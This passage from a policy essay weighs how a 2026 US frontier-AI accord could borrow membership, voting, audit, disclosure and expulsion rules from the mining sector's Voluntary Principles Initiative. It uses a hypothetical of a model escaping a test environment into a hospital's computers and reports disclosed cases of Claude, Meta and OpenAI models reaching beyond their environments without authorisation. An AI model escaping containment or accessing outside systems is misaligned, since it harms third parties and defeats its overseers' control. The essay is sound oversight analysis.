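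The AI accord's wording is also firmer than that of the Voluntary Principles, under which mining companies should "use their influence" over the police. AI companies promise controls to "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The firmer wording is fair because a developer builds and runs its own model, whereas a mine's owner doesn't command the police.

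It is less clear what would count as a breach. Suppose one of the six companies is testing a new model in a closed environment, and the model escapes and gets into a hospital's computers. A critic would say the company had failed to ensure what it promised. The company could answer that it had promised robust controls and had them, and that they failed once.

On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would put their controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review its compliance by the same day.

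These dates let an outsider test part of the accord by asking each company whether it has hired an auditor. But the report of the meeting mentions no consequence for a company that hasn't, and the people who review a company's compliance sit on its own board.

### A trial period that includes the founders

Newcomers to the Voluntary Principles Initiative spend time as Engaged Members, without a vote, but its 2024 rulebook exempts founders from this stage by recognising them all as full members. The exemption matters less now that the Initiative has 69 members. An AI pledge that copied it would exempt the six companies that most need to be tested.

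All six signed the accord more than two months before they agreed on dates for their auditors and minimum standards. They have been in something like an engaged stage since September, while the public has known them as full signatories. Staged entry is worth keeping if it applies to everyone and requires companies to carry out their plans, not just write them. In the Initiative, by contrast, a government gets its vote as soon as the Board approves its national plan.

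The plan should also be public. Member governments already publish their national plans on the Initiative's website. A clause for AI companies might read:

> A company joins as a provisional signatory. Within three months, it publishes a plan with a date for each of its controls. It becomes a full signatory when an independent auditor confirms that the controls are working. If this takes more than twelve months, its provisional status ends and the pledge's website records the lapse.

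The lengths of the three-month and twelve-month periods are debatable. The automatic lapse matters more, because the Initiative's rules for companies state no consequence for an applicant that stalls.

A pledge also needs to specify which company is the member. xAI signed the accord in September, but in December the White House listed SpaceX, not xAI, among the companies at the meeting. Elon Musk heads both, so perhaps only the name has changed. But the next reorganisation could leave the promise with a company that no longer trains models. The Initiative's Board can open a review when a merger or acquisition raises questions. An AI pledge could go further and automatically transfer the promise to whichever company takes over the models.

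### A 75% rule among six companies

The Initiative's formal vote on expulsion requires the support of 75% of the full members present in each pillar. With six companies present, five would have to vote in favour, so any two could block an expulsion. If the accused company can vote, it would need only one other company to vote with it to block its own expulsion.

Much depends on who counts as present:

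| Situation, with all six companies attending | Companies counted | Votes needed to expel | What blocks expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accused votes | 6 | 5 | The accused and one ally |
| The accused can't vote but counts as present | 6 | 5 | One ally |
| The accused can't vote and doesn't count | 5 | 4 | Two allies |
| The accused and one recused company don't count | 4 | 3 | Two allies |
| The accused and one recused company can't vote but count as present | 6 | 5 | Nobody needs to, since only four can vote |

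The last row describes a real danger for an AI pledge. Nvidia sells the chips that many developers use to train their models. If Nvidia had to recuse itself from votes on its customers, as the Initiative's conflict-of-interest rule suggests, a careless definition of "present" would make it impossible to expel any of them.

Lowering the threshold to two-thirds wouldn't help if the accused company isn't counted. Two-thirds of the remaining five is 3.33, so four companies would still have to agree.

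The result also depends on who takes part. The Initiative's quorum is 51% of each pillar, including proxies, so a pillar of six companies would need four. If only four took part, three of them could expel the fourth.

The government pillar would be worse. The United States is the only government that has signed the accord, and 75% of one rounds up to one, so it could veto any expulsion. If two more governments joined, each of the three would have a veto, because 75% of three is 2.25, which rounds up to three. Individual members would lose their veto only once the pillar had at least four.

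The accord has no NGO pillar. The White House's task force, announced on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force, is due to consult public interest groups, consumers and religious organisations, among others, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Consultation gives these groups no say over who stays in the accord. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

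Voting by pillar therefore fails in a group this small, and antitrust risk is another reason not to let the companies decide. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's antitrust policies apply throughout its Compliance Review Process. Gold miners sell at a world price, so they gain few customers when a rival gets into trouble over its guards' conduct. But AI developers compete for the same customers, so if five of them voted to expel the sixth, they could look like a cartel punishing a competitor.

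A small panel would avoid most of this:

> A panel of five decides on expulsion by simple majority. Companies nominate one panelist, governments two and NGOs two. No panelist may work for, advise or own shares in a signatory. The accused company may reply in writing and in person.

Three votes would be enough, and neither the companies' nominee nor the governments' two nominees could block the other members. The companies may never accept a panel they can't outvote. If they insist on deciding among themselves, they need at least a rule that the accused company, and any company that recuses itself, doesn't count towards the threshold.

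### Who pays the auditor

The Initiative's rules on independence would transfer well to an AI pledge, but auditors would need them most. NGOs' yearly disclosures of money from other members go to the Board, so outsiders don't see them.

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and presumably negotiates the fee and the questions too. A mining company that hires a social auditor is in much the same position.

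AI adds a kind of dependence that money doesn't capture. An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model needs access to it, and only the developer can grant that. A research group might refuse every payment from the company that tested its model near the hospital's network, and still go easy on it for fear of losing access to the next model. Disclosure should cover this too:

> Auditors, evaluators and NGOs publish each year what they received from each signatory, including money, computing credits and early access to models, and what each item was for. An auditor may not sell other services to a company while auditing it or for twelve months afterwards.

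The Initiative also bars members from new commercial relationships with an applicant. An AI pledge should probably drop that rule for companies, because it would not improve safety and would force a member such as Nvidia to stop taking new orders from any developer that applied to join.

### False information and honest mistakes

The Initiative treats false information as a ground for termination only if a member provided it deliberately and knowingly. This ground is worth adopting in a frontier AI pledge, but the test of intent is too weak for AI because the developer usually holds nearly all the evidence.

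Suppose the company in the hospital example falsely reports that its model never left the test environment. If its managers had read the logs, they lied. If nobody had read them, the statement was not knowingly false and the company would be safe under the Initiative's test, which gives companies a reason not to check their logs.

The duty to act in good faith during a compliance review is stricter, since it includes providing accurate information, whatever the member knew. But a breach of that duty is not in itself one of the five termination thresholds. An AI pledge could combine the two:

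> A company may lose its place if it gives an auditor, the panel or the public false information about a model, either knowingly or without making a reasonable check. A company is not in breach if it corrects a mistake within 14 days of discovering it.

The last sentence is meant to protect companies that disclose incidents, since a pledge that expelled companies for such incidents would start with those that had made them public. Before they signed the accord, three of the six had disclosed incidents of the kind it is meant to prevent. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their environments.

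The 14-day period leaves a loophole, because the company can claim it discovered the mistake only last week. The auditor would need to see the logs and the internal messages about them to check this.

### How long a company should have to fix a problem

The Initiative's suspension procedure, which normally takes 30 to 48 months to reach expulsion, would be far too slow for AI.

Suppose one of the six had no minimum standards in place on 31 January 2027, and a body with the Initiative's rules wrote to it the next day. The body could expel it in August 2029 at the earliest and, without further delays, in February 2031 at the latest. Trump, who signed the accord, would have left office in January 2029, before the members could vote.

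The companies gave themselves four months from signing to put minimum standards in place, while the Initiative's route to expulsion would take 30 to 48 months. Developers also tend to replace their leading models within months, so the model that caused the complaint would probably be out of use by the time of the vote.

A mining company can fairly ask for time, since it may have to replace a security firm or persuade a ministry to move a police unit. Some AI controls may also take months to build. But hiring an auditor or submitting a report doesn't take months, and a developer can stop a dangerous test the same day.

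Some of the Initiative's procedures are much faster. The members can hold an extraordinary Plenary by teleconference on three weeks' notice. A unanimous Board can change the rules immediately, subject to ratification at the next Plenary. That power would suit a technology that keeps producing new problems. The Board also has 21 days to respond to a concern about how it administers the rules.

With these parts as a model, a cure period for AI could be short:

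> A company that misses an audit or report deadline has 30 days to put this right. If it doesn't, its suspension is automatic and public. If a model reaches an outside system without permission, the company stops all similar tests until the auditor confirms the repair. If a suspension lasts six months, the panel then has three weeks to decide whether to expel the company.

Under this clause, the company that missed the January date would be suspended in early March 2027, and the panel would decide by late September, less than eight months after the letter.

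### What should stay confidential

Copying the Initiative's rule that documents are confidential by default would be a mistake for a frontier AI pledge. The US government has already had a similar argument over AI.

In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release. In September, a coalition of advocates asked him to publish the framework behind it. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to the models. The request was modest, since it concerned the rules of the review and not the results for any particular model.

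Some secrecy is justified. A full account of how the model got into the hospital would help anyone who wanted to do the same, and an auditor's notes on biological risks could be even more dangerous. But most of the Initiative's reasons for secrecy, such as protecting witnesses in small villages, don't apply to an AI pledge. Publishing how often a company's models left their test environments, for example, wouldn't expose anyone in that way.

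At the meeting of 3 December, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries affecting cryptography, the codes that protect data, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be right, but an outsider can't judge a conclusion like this without the evidence, or at least without knowing who checked it and how.

The default should therefore be the opposite of the Initiative's:

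> The pledge's website shows each company's status, its auditor, the date and scope of the latest audit, the overall finding, the number of incidents in which a model reached an outside system, and any missed deadline. The auditor may withhold technical details that would help an attacker, for up to twelve months at a time, and must announce that it has done so.

The auditor makes this decision because the company would be tempted to call embarrassing details dangerous. Companies will reasonably object that a public count makes the company that monitors most carefully look like the worst offender, so the figures would need a note on how each company looks for incidents.

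### Coming back after expulsion

The Initiative's fixed wait of twelve months before an expelled member can reapply makes little sense for AI, because some failures take much longer to fix than others. A company expelled for having no auditor could hire one in a few weeks, and keeping it out for the rest of the year would only postpone the audit. A company that had lied about the hospital might need new managers before anyone believed it again, which could take more than a year.

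The Initiative's waiting period also doesn't apply to a member that resigns before the vote. In a pledge with six companies, members could easily notice and use that gap.

> A company that is expelled or resigns during a review may apply again once an independent auditor confirms that it has corrected the failure. The website keeps the date and the reason for its departure.

### Where the analogy breaks down

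The small number of developers affects expulsion as well as voting. The Initiative could lose one of its 29 voting companies and carry on much as before, but an AI pledge that expelled one of its six would lose a sixth of its companies, possibly including the one with the most capable model. Everyone involved, including the company under review, would know this.

Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are already outside the accord. The Initiative also has many non-members, but a well-run mine can protect its neighbours even if the next mine hasn't joined, while a careful AI developer can't protect a hospital from another company's model.

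Governments also have different interests. All six signatories are based in the United States, whose government buys AI systems and may one day regulate them. Crowell & Moring quote the Super Intelligence Force's mission as making sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". A government with that aim will be reluctant to expel one of the country's leading developers, especially if it uses the company's models.

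Harm from a mine's security arrangements usually happens near the mine. The gold mine's owner knows which villages to consult, and an NGO can go there. In the AI example, the hospital could be in any country, and that country's government would have no seat in an accord signed only by the United States. The talks of 2000 similarly left out the host countries.

The biggest difference may be the lack of complainants. The villagers at the gold mine know that someone shot at them, and roughly who did it. The hospital may never notice that a model was in its network, or may blame an ordinary criminal for the intrusion. People harmed less obviously, for example by a model's bad medical advice, may have nothing in common except the product they used. The developer often learns of the harm before anyone else does, and sometimes no one else finds out.

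An AI pledge therefore can't rely on victims to start a case, as the Initiative in practice relies on members and NGOs that hear about a shooting. The auditor should be able to start one from the logs. The Initiative's requirement that companies offer a complaints process is still useful for those who do find out, if complaints go to someone other than the company:

> Anyone with evidence that a signatory's model entered a system without permission, or caused other serious harm, may send it to the auditor. The auditor replies within 14 days and passes credible complaints to the panel.

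### What an expelled developer would lose

At present, a company removed from the accord would lose very little. It could still train and sell its models, but it would lose its place in the regular meetings on standards and some goodwill at the White House. It might also lose some trust. Mark Zuckerberg wrote after the signing that the commitments should give people more confidence in the labs' technology, and an expelled company could hardly claim that benefit.

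The government could give companies a stronger reason to stay in good standing by buying models only from those that do. This is the quickest option, because it needs no general law on AI. But a government that depends on a model may not want to switch suppliers over a late audit. A president could also misuse the rule by threatening a company's standing, and with it the company's federal contracts, over a dispute unrelated to safety. It would be safer to write the audit itself into the contract, so that any company with a good report could qualify, whether or not it had signed the pledge.

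An audit law would do more, and the signatories accept that codifying their commitments may make sense over time. A legal duty to have an independent audit would apply to companies that never joined and to those that had left, so a company couldn't avoid an audit by resigning. The EU's Code already works somewhat like this, since the AI Act applies to a developer whether or not it signs. The pledge would then matter less, but it could still address risks that the law doesn't yet cover.

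Pressure could also come from customers, as it does in the gold trade, where the London Bullion Market Association accredits refineries. Hospitals, banks or insurers could refuse models without a current audit. But no single body plays the association's role for AI. Large cloud companies might come closest, but they often develop models themselves, so Google, for example, would be judging its competitors.

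### Talk first or suspend first?

People who prefer dialogue can cite the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed. Other companies can learn from a failure only if they hear about it, and a developer that expects suspension may consult its lawyers before telling anyone else. A suspended company also keeps its models and engineers, and mainly loses contact with the people who might have persuaded it to be more careful. Since companies can leave a voluntary pledge whenever they like, a harsh rule may leave it without members.

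Automatic penalties also have a practical problem. The companies have no common method of testing, so two competent auditors could look at the same controls and disagree on whether they were "robust". Suspending a company on one auditor's opinion would be unfair, and probably unwise with only six members.

No expulsions from the Initiative have been publicly announced, which is an argument for automatic suspension. Each stage of its procedures depends on somebody deciding to act against a company they know and may do business with, and an automatic rule removes that decision. The UN Global Compact was able to delist hundreds of companies for missing reports because nobody had to argue about each one.

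Members of the Initiative can talk to a mining company for a year while it retrains its guards. In that time, an AI developer whose controls have failed may release another model with the same weakness.

Whether automatic suspension or dialogue is better depends on what has gone wrong. Suspension should be automatic when a company fails to hire an auditor, give it access or publish the summary on time, because these failures are matters of fact. Until the companies agree on standards, it takes judgement to decide whether a company's controls were good enough to keep a model out of the hospital's computers, so dialogue makes sense there, with a deadline and a published result.

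Automatic suspension would make the choice of auditor much more important. A company could avoid missed deadlines and failed audits by picking a lenient firm or replacing a strict one halfway through. The pledge would need a list of approved auditors, and someone other than the company to assign them.
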